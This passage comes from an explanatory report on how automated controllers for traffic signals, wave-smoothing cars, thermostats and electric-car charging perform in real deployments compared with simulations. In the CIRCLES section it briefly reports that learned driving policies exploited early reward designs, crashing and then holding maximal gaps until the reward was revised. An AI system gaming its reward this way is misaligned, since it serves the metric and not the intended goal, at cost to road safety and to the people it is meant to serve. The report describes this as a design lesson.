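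A controller at one junction would probably have little effect on the number of trips. If passing through takes a minute, a 23 per cent cut saves 14 seconds, which is about 1 per cent of a 20-minute commute. Few people would make an extra journey for that, though some drivers might switch from a parallel road that used to take equally long. If a city installed the controller at ten junctions along the same commute, the saving would exceed two minutes, and extra journeys would become more plausible. Researchers therefore can't use a pilot at one junction to learn how drivers would respond to a citywide system.

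The design of the Manchester test also limits what it could have detected. VivaCity ran an A/B test at one junction, with its controller running the signals between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. If such a test alternates between the old and new control, as a switchback test does, drivers cannot count on a faster journey, so the test will miss most of their response to faster journeys. In Cambridge, a before-and-after comparison of traffic would have been unreliable because the pandemic was still changing when and how much people drove in 2021.

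Rerouting could make the controller perform worse, as well as harming traffic on the road. Kwesiga and colleagues trained a controller on one pattern of origins and destinations, and it did worse on very different patterns. A controller that draws cars from other roads changes the pattern at its own junction. Training on diverse patterns offers some protection if they include the one the controller creates.

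One of the Greater Cambridge Partnership's aims was to get people to switch to more sustainable forms of transport by cutting delays for those who used them. The signals reduced pedestrian waiting by 30 per cent, but finding out whether more people then chose to walk would require counting pedestrians and cars over many months.

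## One hundred wave-smoothing cars on a Nashville highway

In November 2022, 100 cars with automated speed control joined the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. CIRCLES, a consortium of American universities, deployed them to smooth stop-and-go traffic for everyone on the road, and estimated that this could cut energy use by 10 per cent or more. Unlike a traffic signal, which can force drivers to stop, the cars could only influence the drivers behind them, who might follow, overtake or cut in front.

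### How a gap absorbs a wave

On a crowded freeway, when one driver brakes a little, the next brakes slightly later and harder. The disturbance grows from car to car until some cars stop, although nothing blocks the road. *A Review of Stop-and-Go Traffic Wave Suppression Strategies* (He, Laval and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting stop-and-go wave as a queue that moves backwards along the road at 10 to 20 kilometres per hour, often for tens of kilometres. Cars join it at the back and leave at the front, burning extra fuel each time they speed up again.

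Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres per second (34 mph) meets a wave, slows to 5 metres per second for 20 seconds and then returns to 15. A driver close behind has to do the same. A controlled car that learns of the wave 20 seconds in advance can slow to 10 metres per second at once and hold that speed for 40 seconds. Its gap to the car ahead grows by 100 metres in the first 20 seconds and shrinks by 100 metres in the next 20. It loses no time compared with the close follower and never drops below 10 metres per second. The same is true of the cars behind it, provided they don't overtake.

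Stern, Cui and colleagues tested wave smoothing on a circular track 260 metres long, with one controlled car among 21 or 22 (*Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, 2017). The controlled car reduced the variance in speed by 50 to 80 per cent and fuel use by 20 to 40 per cent, according to *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024). But the track had a single lane, so nobody could enter the gap ahead of the controlled car, and the other drivers were university employees. The ring-road experiments also had about seven waves per mile, roughly ten times as many as on a real freeway, according to *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2026).

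### Training behind a recorded car

Jang and colleagues trained the CIRCLES policy in a one-lane simulator. The first car replays speeds that an instrumented car recorded on I-24. The controlled car follows it, and 24 simulated human drivers follow the controlled car. Simulating the whole freeway would have been slow and needed careful calibration, whereas the recordings already contained real traffic waves.

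The human drivers obey the Intelligent Driver Model, a widely used formula for how people follow the car in front. It sets a driver's acceleration to

a[1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²], where s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv/(2√(ab)).

Here v is the driver's speed, s is the gap to the car ahead, and Δv is how fast the driver is closing in on it. The driver wants to travel at v₀, 35 metres per second, and to keep a gap of s\*. This gap is the sum of a minimum s₀ of 2 metres, the distance covered in a time gap T of 1.24 seconds, and an allowance for the closing speed. The constant a is ordinary acceleration, 1.3 metres per second squared, and b is comfortable braking, 2 metres per second squared.

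At a steady 15 metres per second, the formula gives a gap of 21 metres. If the car ahead suddenly slows by 5 metres per second, the desired gap jumps to 44 metres and the driver brakes at 4.4 metres per second squared, more than twice the comfortable rate. Jang and colleagues chose the parameters so that such disturbances grow along the line, as they do on I-24. They also built a lane-changing model from data to test the controller when cars cut in. That test is informative only if drivers respond to unusually large gaps as they do to ordinary ones.

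The reward was mainly the negative of the fuel burned, but the team had to revise it several times. The first version counted only the controlled car's fuel and acceleration, and the trained cars crashed, presumably because a crash ended the run and its penalties. The second penalised gaps that were too small or too large, but cars still crashed, and controllers that cut their own car's fuel use did not save fuel for the traffic. In the third, the team also counted the fuel of the 24 followers and made the policy look further ahead. The crashes stopped, but the car always kept the largest gap allowed, so the fourth version added a small penalty for the size of the gap.

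Two overrides limited the policy. One braked if the car would reach the car ahead within six seconds, calculated from a deliberately exaggerated estimate of its own speed. At 30 metres per second, this required a gap of at least 30 metres. The other accelerated if the gap exceeded 120 metres or six seconds of travel, whichever was larger. Without some limit on gaps, the policy would have used the least energy by stopping altogether.

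The controller used on the road had less direct control. It ran on nearly 100 ordinary Nissan Rogues by changing the speed and gap settings of their factory cruise control, and the cars' own safety functions stayed in place. It received a signal showing whether there was a car within about 80 metres ahead, but not the distance to that car. For advance warning it relied on the Speed Planner, a program on a central server. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that this program combined outside traffic data with reports from the controlled cars and sent target speeds over the mobile network. The outside data were about three minutes old and averaged over stretches of 500 to 800 metres. A wave moves 500 to 1,000 metres in three minutes, so these data could place it a whole stretch away from its true position.

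### Gains in simulation

The deployed type of controller increased miles per gallon by 9.1 per cent in one congested scenario based on I-24 data, with 4 per cent of cars controlled. An earlier type, which set the car's acceleration directly, improved fuel efficiency by 12.67 per cent in a single run with 200 cars, 5 per cent of them controlled.

Jang and colleagues also compared candidate controllers in three kinds of traffic, again with 4 per cent of cars controlled. The table shows the results for the controller they chose, with their miles-per-gallon figures converted into fuel saved. The ranges cover two versions of the Speed Planner.

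| Simulated traffic | Fuel saved per mile | Change in average speed | Change in throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, crawling at about 12 mph | 3% | +9% | +15% |
| Large waves, about 40 mph | 17–23% | −2% | +2 to 3% |
| Free flow, about 72 mph | None | Under +1% | About +2% |

The 23 per cent saving therefore applies to traffic with large waves and to the better of the two planners. In miles per gallon, the same result is a 30 per cent gain, which looks almost a third bigger. The simulated traffic in each of the first two rows also came from a single recorded drive.

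The chosen controller combines two policies and switches between them at 60 mph. A city that considered only fuel savings would have picked the low-speed policy, which would have saved at least 25 per cent of the fuel in free-flowing traffic by slowing everyone from 72 mph to 52 mph or less.

An earlier trial with four cars on I-24 had suggested that the simulator was accurate. The researchers used it to replay the recorded trips of the controlled cars and the cars ahead of them, and reported a small sim-to-real gap. This is good evidence about how the controller reacts to a given car in front. But the fuel saving depends mostly on how drivers behind the controlled car react, which replaying the car in front cannot test.

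### The test week

Trained drivers drove the cars in loops of about seven miles each way. The controller was meant to operate only westbound, the direction of the morning jams.

| Day | Main fleet | Experimental cars | Faults recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 14 November | More than 80 cars on factory cruise control | 5 with the learned controller | Delayed response to commands; Speed Planner sending default values or nothing; unreliable direction check; speed setting jumping to 59 mph at a standstill |
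| Tuesday 15 | None, because of bad weather | 8 with the learned controller | None listed |
| Wednesday 16 | More than 80 with the learned controller | 10 | Some eastbound positions read as westbound; server offline for about 10 minutes |
| Thursday 17 | More than 80 with the learned controller | 10 with a fix for the server | Server slow or not responding |
| Friday 18 | 100 with the learned controller | None | None listed |

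The simulator could not have revealed most of these faults because it did not contain the parts that failed. For example, its single lane ran in one direction, but the real software had to detect which way each car was heading. Westbound I-24 runs north-west there, so the software classified a car as westbound if its GPS latitude had risen since the last reading. When a westbound car stood still in a jam, GPS noise could make its latitude appear to fall, and the software then classified it as eastbound. By the end of the week, the software compared the car's last ten positions with a map and took a majority vote.

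The simulator's assumptions about delay were wrong. For the earlier type of controller, Jang and colleagues had assumed that the car achieves a requested acceleration instantly. For the deployed type, they used an approximate model of the factory cruise control, but on Monday the real cruise control responded late. Delay between a request and its effect was also the most damaging mismatch in the traffic-signal benchmark by Al Rafi and colleagues.

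An exponentially growing computation in the Speed Planner caused the server fault. The team fixed it by running the query periodically and storing the answer, which made responses more than 100 times faster. So Friday was the only day the whole fleet ran the intended system without a recorded fault.

### What the cameras recorded

The I-24 MOTION system has 276 cameras along the 4.2-mile test stretch. Software turned the video into about 600,000 vehicle tracks each morning. Jang and colleagues estimated fuel use from each vehicle's type, speed and acceleration and the slope of the road. Few cities have data this good, but it cannot show how the same traffic would have moved without the controlled cars.

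Comparing Friday with Tuesday or Monday does not isolate the controller's effect. Speeds and accelerations covered a smaller range on Friday than on Tuesday, when the main fleet stayed parked, as one would expect if the controller worked. But Tuesday's weather was bad, which changes how people drive, as Jang and colleagues acknowledge, and eight experimental cars were still on the road. They also considered comparisons between days unreliable because traffic varies so much. On Monday, more than 80 of the fleet's cars drove on factory cruise control, which makes the fleet's presence more comparable, but one morning of data is not enough to separate the controller's effect from ordinary variation.

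The main analysis therefore compares vehicles on the same mornings, Wednesday to Friday between 7 and 9 a.m. It groups them by distance from the nearest active controlled car ahead, in 50-metre steps. Vehicles close behind a controlled car drove more slowly on average, varied less in speed and burned less fuel at any given moment than vehicles farther back.

In Friday's data, Jang and colleagues also measured how widely speeds and accelerations were spread among the slower vehicles. The determinant of the covariance matrix was 10.23 within 300 metres of a controlled car, 29 per cent lower than the 14.40 between 300 and 600 metres. The determinant is proportional to the square of the area that the data cover, so the area was only 16 per cent smaller. They call their findings preliminary and give no percentage for the fuel saved on the road.

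### How the comparison could mislead

Distance from a controlled car partly measures how dense the traffic is. Suppose every fiftieth car is controlled but has no effect on traffic. Half the cars are in slow traffic, 20 metres apart and moving at 10 metres per second, and the other half in fast traffic, 50 metres apart and moving at 20 metres per second. Controlled cars then average 1,000 metres apart in the slow traffic and 2,500 metres apart in the fast traffic.

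If the controlled cars are spread at random, 70 per cent of the vehicles 100 metres behind one are in slow traffic, compared with about half of those 1,500 metres behind. The average speed rises with distance from 13 to 15 metres per second, and its standard deviation rises from 4.6 to 5.0. Both trends match what Jang and colleagues found, even though the controller in this example has no effect. Their Friday analysis of slower vehicles reduces the problem by leaving out free-flowing traffic, but its cut-off of 23 metres per second can still include both crawling queues and roads with moderate waves.

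Another weakness of the fuel comparison is that it uses fuel per second, which is usually lower for slower cars. A car that burns 0.8 grams per second at 10 metres per second uses 80 grams per kilometre, while one that burns 0.9 grams per second at 12 metres per second uses 75. The slower car looks better in the analysis but uses more fuel over the same distance.

Interference could bias the result in either direction. If a controlled car smooths traffic for a kilometre behind it, the distant vehicles benefit too, and the comparison understates the effect. But a car that slows down to open a gap can also start a new wave farther back. A paper by He and colleagues describes a Dutch freeway trial in which lower speed limits, meant to dissolve waves, triggered secondary ones. If that happened on I-24, the controller would have slowed the distant vehicles and made the nearby ones look better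 by comparison.

*Traffic Smoothing Using Explicit Local Controllers* reports that, in a separate experiment during the same week, a single automated car running a hand-designed controller reduced speed oscillations in rush-hour traffic. This makes it more plausible that the larger fleet smoothed some waves, but provides little evidence of how much fuel the fleet saved.

### The 35 per cent and the 12 to 16 per cent

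In a table of earlier research, Ji and colleagues credit the CIRCLES learned controller with cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 35 per cent in simulation and 12 to 16 per cent in the field. They cite the 2025 journal version of the work by Jang and colleagues. The 2024 version contains neither figure. The highest simulated saving it reports for the deployed controller is 23 per cent, and it reports no measurement of the overall saving in the field.

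Three researchers who worked with Ji were also on Jang's team, so the numbers may come from later analysis rather than a mistake. The field figure could, for instance, be the difference in fuel use between vehicles near a controlled car and vehicles far from one. If so, it would have the same weaknesses as that comparison and would not be a saving for the road as a whole. A city should not treat 12 to 16 per cent as a measured benefit unless it can see what the vehicles were compared with.

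The drop from 35 to between 12 and 16 per cent does not measure the sim-to-real gap, because the two figures may refer to different traffic and the share of controlled cars probably differed. Jang and colleagues simulated traffic in which 4 or 5 per cent of cars were controlled. In the test week, only about 1 per cent of the camera data points came from controlled cars, although that figure includes both directions and hours when fewer of them were active. To measure the gap, the team would have to rerun the simulator with Friday's traffic and share of controlled cars, then compare the result with a reliable estimate of the real effect.

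### Cut-ins and tailgating

Ji and colleagues report that in earlier field experiments some drivers cut into the large gaps ahead of the controlled cars, and others, impatient at being held up, followed too closely. They don't say how often this happened, and Jang and colleagues give no count for the test week.

Cars that cut in can quickly fill the gap a controlled car leaves. In the earlier example, the controlled car needed 100 metres of extra space. At 15 metres per second, each car that cuts in takes up about 26 metres, 5 for itself and 21 for its following distance, so four would fill the space. The controlled car must then either slow down again, which delays everyone behind it, or meet the wave without a buffer. Tailgating behind the controlled car also reduces the benefit, because a driver who follows too closely has to brake hard at every small change in speed. The simulated drivers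 never tailgate out of impatience; they aim for the same time gap of 1.24 seconds however slowly the car ahead is going.

These reactions are part of the behavioural response, and a permanent deployment could bring more of them. The learned controller ran on most of the fleet for three mornings, which gave commuters little time to learn that certain cars leave gaps or to switch to I-24 because it flows better. With more time, they might also stop minding the gaps.

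### The saving with a smaller gap

Ji and colleagues estimated how much carbon dioxide smoother driving could cut without letting a car fall far behind its original position. They reconstructed more than 500,000 trips from traffic speeds measured on I-24 on weekday mornings over nine weeks in 2024. For each trip with an average speed below 50 mph, they computed a smoother one with the same start, finish and travel time. The smoothed car could never get ahead of the original or fall more than 0.1 mile (about 160 metres) behind it. They then estimated the emissions of both trips with the US Environmental Protection Agency's standard model.

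The average saving for passenger cars was 9.8 to 14.1 per cent, depending on the lane. Daily averages ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 per cent, with the lowest on a day with lane closures and severe jams. That low figure agrees with the CIRCLES simulation, where the controller saved little fuel in a crawling queue. Because savings varied so much from day to day, comparing one Tuesday with one Friday is risky.

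The estimate is a potential saving, since no car drove the smoothed trips. The calculation has data for the whole trip in advance, whereas the Speed Planner worked with data that were minutes old. The calculation also limits the gap without modelling whether other drivers would enter it, and 160 extra metres leave room for about six cars. However, a limit of 32 metres (0.02 miles), which leaves room for about one car, still gave savings of 6 to 11 per cent, so a controller with modest gaps may achieve much of the benefit with fewer cut-ins.

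Ji and colleagues consider their estimate conservative because several cars smoothing traffic together could save more. But the estimate covers only the smoothing car's own emissions. If 4 per cent of cars each saved 12 per cent and the others drove as before, emissions on the road would fall by about half a per cent. Any larger saving would have to come from the drivers behind the smoothing cars.

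## Thermostats and car chargers in homes

A smart thermostat switches the heating or cooling on and off to follow a schedule of target temperatures (setpoints). A household can overrule it with a tap on a phone, whereas drivers on Interstate 24 could only overtake the controlled cars or cut in. Many American utilities subsidise smart thermostats because simulations predict that they save energy.

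### A saving that did not appear

Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022), in *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*, tested such a prediction in two randomised experiments in California. Recruiters at malls, markets and festivals signed up 1,385 volunteer households in 2012 and early 2013. About half were offered a free smart thermostat with professional installation, and the rest kept their existing one. The smart thermostat learned how quickly each home warmed and cooled, showed owners how their settings compared with those of similar households, and let them change the temperature from a phone. It was successfully installed in 73 per cent of the homes offered one.

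The researchers had more than 16 million hourly electricity readings and almost 700,000 daily gas readings from an 18-month period. They took their forecast from a reference manual of the kind that utilities use to justify spending on efficiency programmes. Such manuals draw mainly on engineering simulations and surveys. The table compares the manual's predictions with the measured effect in homes that installed the device. The 95 per cent intervals are calculated from the standard errors that Brandon and colleagues report.

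| | Forecast | Measured | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1.3% less | 0.1% less | 3.9% less to 3.7% more |
| Natural gas | 4.0% less | 1.7% more | 2.2% less to 5.6% more |

The gas result contradicts the forecast, but the electricity result is consistent with it, because a saving of 1.3 per cent lies well inside the interval. Brandon and colleagues write that their fullest model also rejects the electricity forecast, but the standard error in their table is too large to support that claim.

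### What the overrides explain

The thermostats also logged almost four million events in 372 homes. Nearly every household set a schedule, usually on the day of installation, which rules out the simplest explanation, that people never programmed the device. The average setpoints were 64°F for heating and 79°F for cooling, which use slightly less energy than the 68°F and 78°F that the US Department of Energy recommends. But households overrode their schedules 1.7 times a day on average, usually to a warmer temperature in winter and a cooler one in summer.

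A few overrides can cancel a schedule's savings. Suppose a schedule lowers the temperature by four degrees for eight hours a night, a reduction of 32 degree-hours. Heat loss is roughly proportional to the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature, so two overrides that each raise the temperature by four degrees for four hours offset the whole reduction.

Brandon and colleagues then divided the homes with smart thermostats by how people used the devices. Homes with more scheduled setpoints than the median used 8 per cent less gas than the control group, and the 10 per cent of homes with the most scheduled setpoints used 19 per cent less. The researchers conclude that the engineers' forecasts hold for people who use the device as the engineers assumed. They also warn that this comparison is not causal, since people who program a thermostat diligently may have been cutting back anyway.

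Overrides are less closely linked to the failure to save gas than their number suggests. Households that rarely overrode the schedule did not use significantly less gas than the control group. Only the tenth of households with the most overrides used clearly more gas, about 32 per cent more.

The control group may account for part of the gap. In their simplest form, engineering studies compare a well-programmed smart thermostat with one that holds the same temperature day and night. But many owners of ordinary thermostats turn the heating down when they go to bed or leave the house. Brandon and colleagues could not observe the settings in the control homes, so they can't tell how much of the gap came from overrides and how much from control households already turning their heating down. The choice of baseline raised the same problem with VivaCity's signals.

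### Empty rooms in three residence halls

A forecast can also fail without anyone touching the thermostat. In *Do Occupancy-Responsive Learning Thermostats Save Energy?*, Pritoni, Woolley and Modera (2016) studied three five-storey residence halls at the University of California, Davis, each with 110 bedrooms. When a motion sensor detected that a room was empty, the thermostat let the temperature drift towards a level that used less energy. An engineering consultant had simulated the savings in advance so that the project could qualify for a utility rebate.

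The researchers compared cooling before and after installation in two halls. They also ran a 13-month trial, turning the occupancy feature on and off in alternate weeks. The trial resembles a switchback test, but the order was fixed instead of random. The table shows the consultant's monthly forecasts beside the trial's results.

| Period | Forecast saving | Measured saving |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling, April to June, halls full | 15–32% | 3–10% |
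| Cooling, July to September, few residents | 13–14% | 21–29% |
| Cooling, October, halls full | 16% | 6% |
| Heating, colder months, halls full | 22–49% | 6–8% |

Even in term time, only 60 to 70 per cent of the bedrooms were occupied on average. The heating and cooling units in empty rooms almost never ran, yet the temperature there hardly drifted, most likely because heat flowed between those rooms and the occupied rooms and corridors around them. Neighbouring units then had to provide extra heating or cooling, which limited the saving. In summer, when at most 21 per cent of the rooms were in use, the temperature could drift across whole blocks, and the saving was larger than forecast.

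The consultant's model had lumped all the empty rooms into one zone, so it could not represent an empty room between two occupied ones. This mistake is part of H − S, the simulator's error when behaviour does not change. Correcting it requires knowing which rooms are empty at the same time, not just the building's accurate average occupancy.

Pritoni and colleagues point out that many smart thermostats estimate their own savings from how much less the equipment runs. In these halls, that estimate would have shown large savings in every empty room, even though the building as a whole saved little. Rewarding a learned controller for reducing running time in individual rooms would create the same problem.

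### Predicting overrides in a simulator

A simulator that aims to predict overrides must first account for how differently people use the same device. In *Who Programs Their Thermostat and How?* (2026), Méndez, Meier and colleagues examined records from 1,263 Californian thermostats from 2017 to 2025. In 63 per cent of households, people kept the factory's "home", "sleep" and "away" schedules, set to similar temperatures. These households' settings did not drift over the nine years or change when the pandemic kept people at home in 2020. Another 30 per cent gradually added schedules of their own, and 3 per cent kept the factory schedules but set the winter heating to about 58°F when they were out.

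All the thermostats were made by Ecobee, and their owners had volunteered the data, so the shares may differ elsewhere. They do differ from those in Brandon and colleagues' experiments, where almost everyone programmed the device, perhaps because of professional installation and on-screen prompts. Méndez and colleagues also found that households with more schedules chose temperatures that use less energy, but that the number of schedules did not predict how long the heating or cooling ran. This fits poorly with the earlier study, in which diligent programmers used less gas, and it suggests that a simulator can't simply treat active users as thrifty.

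Overrides matter most in demand-response programmes, in which a utility changes the setpoints in many homes for a few hours when electricity is scarce. *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments* (2025) cites an industry report that up to 30 per cent of households override during such events, and names discomfort as a leading cause. Méndez and colleagues cite research in which overrides eliminated nearly half of the potential reduction in demand, and the size of the imposed temperature change helped to predict when people would override.

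Kane and Sharma (2019), in *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics*, analysed 27,000 thermostats and described a loop in which the building changes temperature, the body registers discomfort, and the person decides whether to act. It matters both how uncomfortable people become and how long that takes. They add that some people may turn the heating up before an event they expect, so that the house stays warm through it. Others already keep their homes at the edge of what they can tolerate, so a further change makes them very uncomfortable.

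*CityLearn v2* (2024), a simulator for controllers of buildings, includes a model of how residents override their thermostats. It groups households by preferred temperature, then uses thermostat records to estimate each group's probability of an override and the size of the change. It uses separate models for summer, winter and the months between, because people behave differently in each.

This example shows why the probability of an override matters when training a controller. Suppose a utility raises the cooling setpoint by d degrees for two hours. At the end of each half-hour, a household that has not yet overridden the change has a d² per cent chance of doing so, after which its temperature returns to normal. The saving is proportional to d multiplied by the number of hours the change lasts.

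| Change in setpoint | Degree-hours if nobody overrides | Degree-hours with overrides | Homes that have overridden by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2°F | 4 | 3.8 | 15% |
| 4°F | 8 | 6.3 | 50% |
| 6°F | 12 | 6.9 | 83% |
| 8°F | 16 | 6.1 | 98% |

A controller trained in a simulator without overrides would choose the 8-degree change, with a predicted yield of 16 degree-hours. The actual yield would be 6.1, slightly less than from a 4-degree change that annoys half as many people. A simulator in which overrides occurred at a constant rate, whatever the temperature, would lead to the same wrong choice, even if its average override rate matched the records.

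The numbers are invented, and real records may not be enough to replace them. Most overrides in those records come from people changing a schedule that they or the manufacturer had set. The same people may react differently when a utility changes the temperature, which is an example of the Lucas critique. A household that has been too hot three times in a week can also leave the programme, and an override model that treats each event separately cannot represent that.

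### Thermostats that did save energy

The experiments by Brandon and colleagues produced one encouraging result. On 18 days when the local utility, Pacific Gas and Electric, asked all its customers to save power, homes with a smart thermostat used 4 per cent less electricity than the control group, and about 4 per cent less in the afternoon hours when the utility most wanted to reduce demand. However, these homes seem to have raised their consumption again before the peak period ended. The thermostats also made no measurable difference during alerts from the state's grid operator. The researchers looked for effects in many subsets of the data, split by weather, hour and price, so a few significant results could arise by chance.

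Brandon and colleagues also discuss two earlier evaluations that they consider better than most. Both compared everyone who was encouraged to install a smart thermostat with people who were not encouraged, which avoids comparing keen adopters with everybody else. They found savings of roughly 1 to 6 per cent. Those results, and the large summer savings in the residence halls, make it implausible that smart thermostats never save energy. They probably save a little in some homes and much more when a building is mostly empty, but this is a weaker claim than the one used to justify the subsidies.

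### One price for every home

Méndez and colleagues recommend that manufacturers adjust the factory schedule to suit the electricity grid, because most owners will never change it. California had about 3.5 million smart thermostats in 2024, so if 63 per cent of their owners keep the factory schedule, adjusting it could affect 2.2 million homes. Those homes would also follow the same timetable. If half of them switched on a 3-kilowatt air conditioner at the same moment, demand would jump by more than 3 gigawatts. This could happen without any household making a mistake, and a test in one home would not reveal the problem.

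*Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter, 2011) analyses a related problem in which homes respond to a price that depends on their demand. The grid operator does not know how consumers will react, so it assumes that demand in the next five minutes will equal demand in the last five and sets the price at the cost of supplying that amount. Consumers change their consumption in response, which makes the forecast wrong, and the operator bases the next price on the new level of demand.

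In a simple version, suppose the current price is x cents per kilowatt-hour above the level at which supply and demand would settle. Demand falls by b megawatts for each extra cent, so it is bx megawatts below its settled level. The next price rises or falls with demand in the last period, by a cents per megawatt, so it will be abx cents too low. Each round therefore multiplies the price's deviation by −ab.

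With a = 0.02 and b = 25, the factor is −0.5. A price that starts one cent too high is half a cent too low in the next period, then a quarter of a cent too high, and the swings die out. With b = 60, the factor is −1.2 and the swings grow. The price goes from one cent too high to 1.2 cents too low, then 1.44 cents too high, and after ten periods, or 50 minutes, it is more than six cents off. In practice the swings would stop growing once homes had switched off everything they could, but the price and the load would keep jumping. The travel-time forecasts in the opening section diverged for the same reason when drivers responded strongly.

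Roozbehani and colleagues proved a general form of this result for curved supply and demand. The market is stable if the price elasticity of consumers (the percentage change in quantity for a 1 per cent change in price) is always smaller than that of producers. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In one of their examples, the ratio of consumer to producer elasticity reaches 2 and the market is still stable, because part of the demand ignores the price.

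They also simulated a day of trading with an average demand of 4 gigawatts. When almost all demand responded to the price, volatility was 51 times as high as without real-time pricing. In another run, where 70 per cent of the original fixed demand remained and the cost curve was less steep, it was 2.3 times as high. Improving the operator's forecast by averaging past demand helped little. In their simulations, such forecasts could not stabilise the market from every starting point once the ratio of elasticities exceeded 1.05.

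The model leaves out limits on power lines and generators, and it lets consumers react at once. Roozbehani and colleagues note that limiting how fast consumers can change their demand would make the market less volatile. Having to walk to a switch limits people in this way, and automatic controllers remove that limit. A thermostat or charger that follows the price perfectly therefore benefits its owner, but large enough numbers of them harm the grid.

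### A new peak at ten o'clock

Most households on time-based tariffs pay prices that the utility fixes months ahead, so their demand can't set off this kind of oscillation, but the households can still all respond at once. Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*, measured this effect with 202 electric cars in Alberta, Canada, between April and December 2023. They were concerned about neighbourhood transformers, which often serve fewer than a dozen homes and can wear out early if demand regularly exceeds their rating.

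After three months of observation, the researchers divided the cars at random into three groups. The control group stayed on a flat price. Owners in the second group earned 3.5 Canadian cents for each kilowatt-hour they charged at home between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. or between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m., a discount of about 19 per cent. Owners in the third group earned the same reward at any hour but let an algorithm choose when to charge, as long as the car was ready by the departure time they had set.

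Electric cars were too rare in Alberta for many to share a transformer. The researchers therefore put the cars into groups of about ten and calculated what would have happened if each group had shared one. Every day they gave each of these "virtual transformers" a random capacity and subtracted the typical demand of ten homes. The remaining capacity was enough for one to three cars to charge at the same time.

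| | Off-peak discount | Managed charging |
|---|---|---|
| Overload in peak hours | 70% less | 66% less |
| Overload in off-peak hours | 133% more | No clear change |
| Highest demand on a transformer, compared with the control group | 24% higher | 17% lower |
| Cars that left the trial | 9 of 70 | 20 of 70 |

The discount moved charging out of the evening peak, as utilities usually want, but it also gave everybody the same reason to start at 10 p.m., and the resulting overload was larger than the one it removed. In Bailey and colleagues' data, cars charged at home on slightly less than half of all days and took on an average of about 22 kilowatt-hours each time, which takes a little over three hours at 7 kilowatts. So four or five cars in a group of ten charge on a typical night, and if they all start at 10 p.m., they exceed a limit of one to three cars charging at once.

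Owners in the managed group overrode the algorithm in only 44 of 5,743 charging sessions. The contrast with thermostats makes sense, because a delay in charging doesn't bother a sleeping owner as long as the car is ready in the morning. However, nine of the 20 cars in the managed group dropped out after a software problem forced their owners to reset a password, and without those cars the difference from the discount group is not statistically significant. But the advantage of managed charging shrank only slightly when the researchers assumed that all the cars that left the trial had gone back to charging like the control group.

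This test used real homes and cars but simulated the wire they shared. Real neighbours may have more similar working hours than the randomly grouped owners did. Bailey and colleagues regrouped the cars in the discount and control groups by similarity and found that overloads could become more frequent in both groups, but the discount still added about the same amount of overload.

### What a random delay can do

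Britain requires home car chargers to add a random delay, so that thousands of them don't switch on in the same second when a cheap period begins. The delay slows the rise to the new peak more than it lowers the peak. If 100,000 cars start charging at 7 kilowatts as soon as the price falls, demand jumps by 700 megawatts. If each charger instead waits a random time of up to ten minutes, demand climbs by 70 megawatts a minute, which gives power stations time to respond.

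After those ten minutes, however, all 100,000 cars charge together for about three hours, and a transformer with room for two cars is just as overloaded as before. The delays would have to last several hours to keep the cars from charging at the same time, and some cars would then not be ready by morning unless the charger had its owner's planned departure time, which the Alberta algorithm used. A random delay also does little against price swings unless it is long enough to spread the response over several pricing periods.

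### When most people decline

Managed charging therefore looks like the better answer, if people sign up for it. The Alberta volunteers had answered advertisements for a charging pilot. Burlig, Bushnell and Rapson (2026), in *If you build it, they may not come*, instead started with nearly every single-family household known to own an electric car in the territory of a utility south of San Francisco. They excluded households with solar panels and randomly assigned the remaining 12,174 to different offers.

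Without a payment, 1.0 per cent of the households agreed to managed charging. An offer of $40 a month, about 15 per cent of the average electricity bill, raised this to only 4.6 per cent. Owners could turn the management off each time they plugged in and still collect the money. About a fifth of those who enrolled never used managed charging. Across all the households that received an offer, electricity use fell by an estimated 0.4 per cent, indistinguishable from zero. Burlig and colleagues found no sizeable shift in the timing of consumption either.

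At an enrolment rate of 4.6 per cent, a transformer serving ten electric cars would have about half a managed car on average, and more than 60 per cent of such transformers would have none. The Alberta result depended on an algorithm that could sequence charging for all ten cars, so it can't carry over to a programme with this level of participation, however well the software works. A simulator that assumed full enrolment could be wrong about almost the entire effect even if it predicted every participant's behaviour correctly.

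The two trials differ in other ways. The Californian algorithm was designed to use cheap, clean electricity and did not protect transformers. All the households in that study already paid less for power at off-peak times, so owners may have felt they had little left to gain. But there is no evidence from the Alberta trial that its 202 volunteers were typical of the people who did not answer the advertisement.

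### What a small trial would miss

If each home with an automatic controller in the price example cuts its demand by half a kilowatt when the price rises by one cent, then in a trial with 200 such homes, b is 0.1 megawatts per cent and the factor −ab is −0.002. The homes respond as intended, their bills fall, and their response has no visible effect on the price. With 50,000 homes that behave the same way, b reaches 25 and the swings still die out. Above 100,000 homes the swings grow, and at 120,000 the factor is −1.2, as in the unstable case.

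Roozbehani and colleagues also concluded that a small share of consumers on real-time prices does not seriously destabilise the grid, and that concern should begin when a large share takes part. Running a small trial for longer or with more precise meters would not help, because the harmful effect is absent from the data.

The same applies to transformers. A single car that starts charging at 10 p.m. fits within the spare capacity, so a trial with one car per street would show the discount cutting the evening peak without overloading the transformer. Even in a larger trial, comparing treated with untreated homes can miss part of the harm because of interference, since overloads and price swings affect both groups.

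A utility can look for the effect before a full rollout by grouping real charging records onto simulated transformers, as Bailey and colleagues did, or by running a trial that varies the share of homes with the controller by area. If prices are set in real time, a simulation built from grouped records also has to recalculate the price after every response and let the homes respond again, because the recorded homes responded to prices they had not influenced.

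## The University of Illinois reopening model of 2020

In August 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign brought about 35,000 undergraduates back to campus. Its researchers had run simulations that forecast that frequent testing would keep the outbreak small. People compared the simulation runs and wrote the rules, so the policy was not an AI controller. But it worked like a controller, because measurements of infections determined who could enter buildings and who had to isolate. Students could ignore these decisions, as households can override a thermostat.

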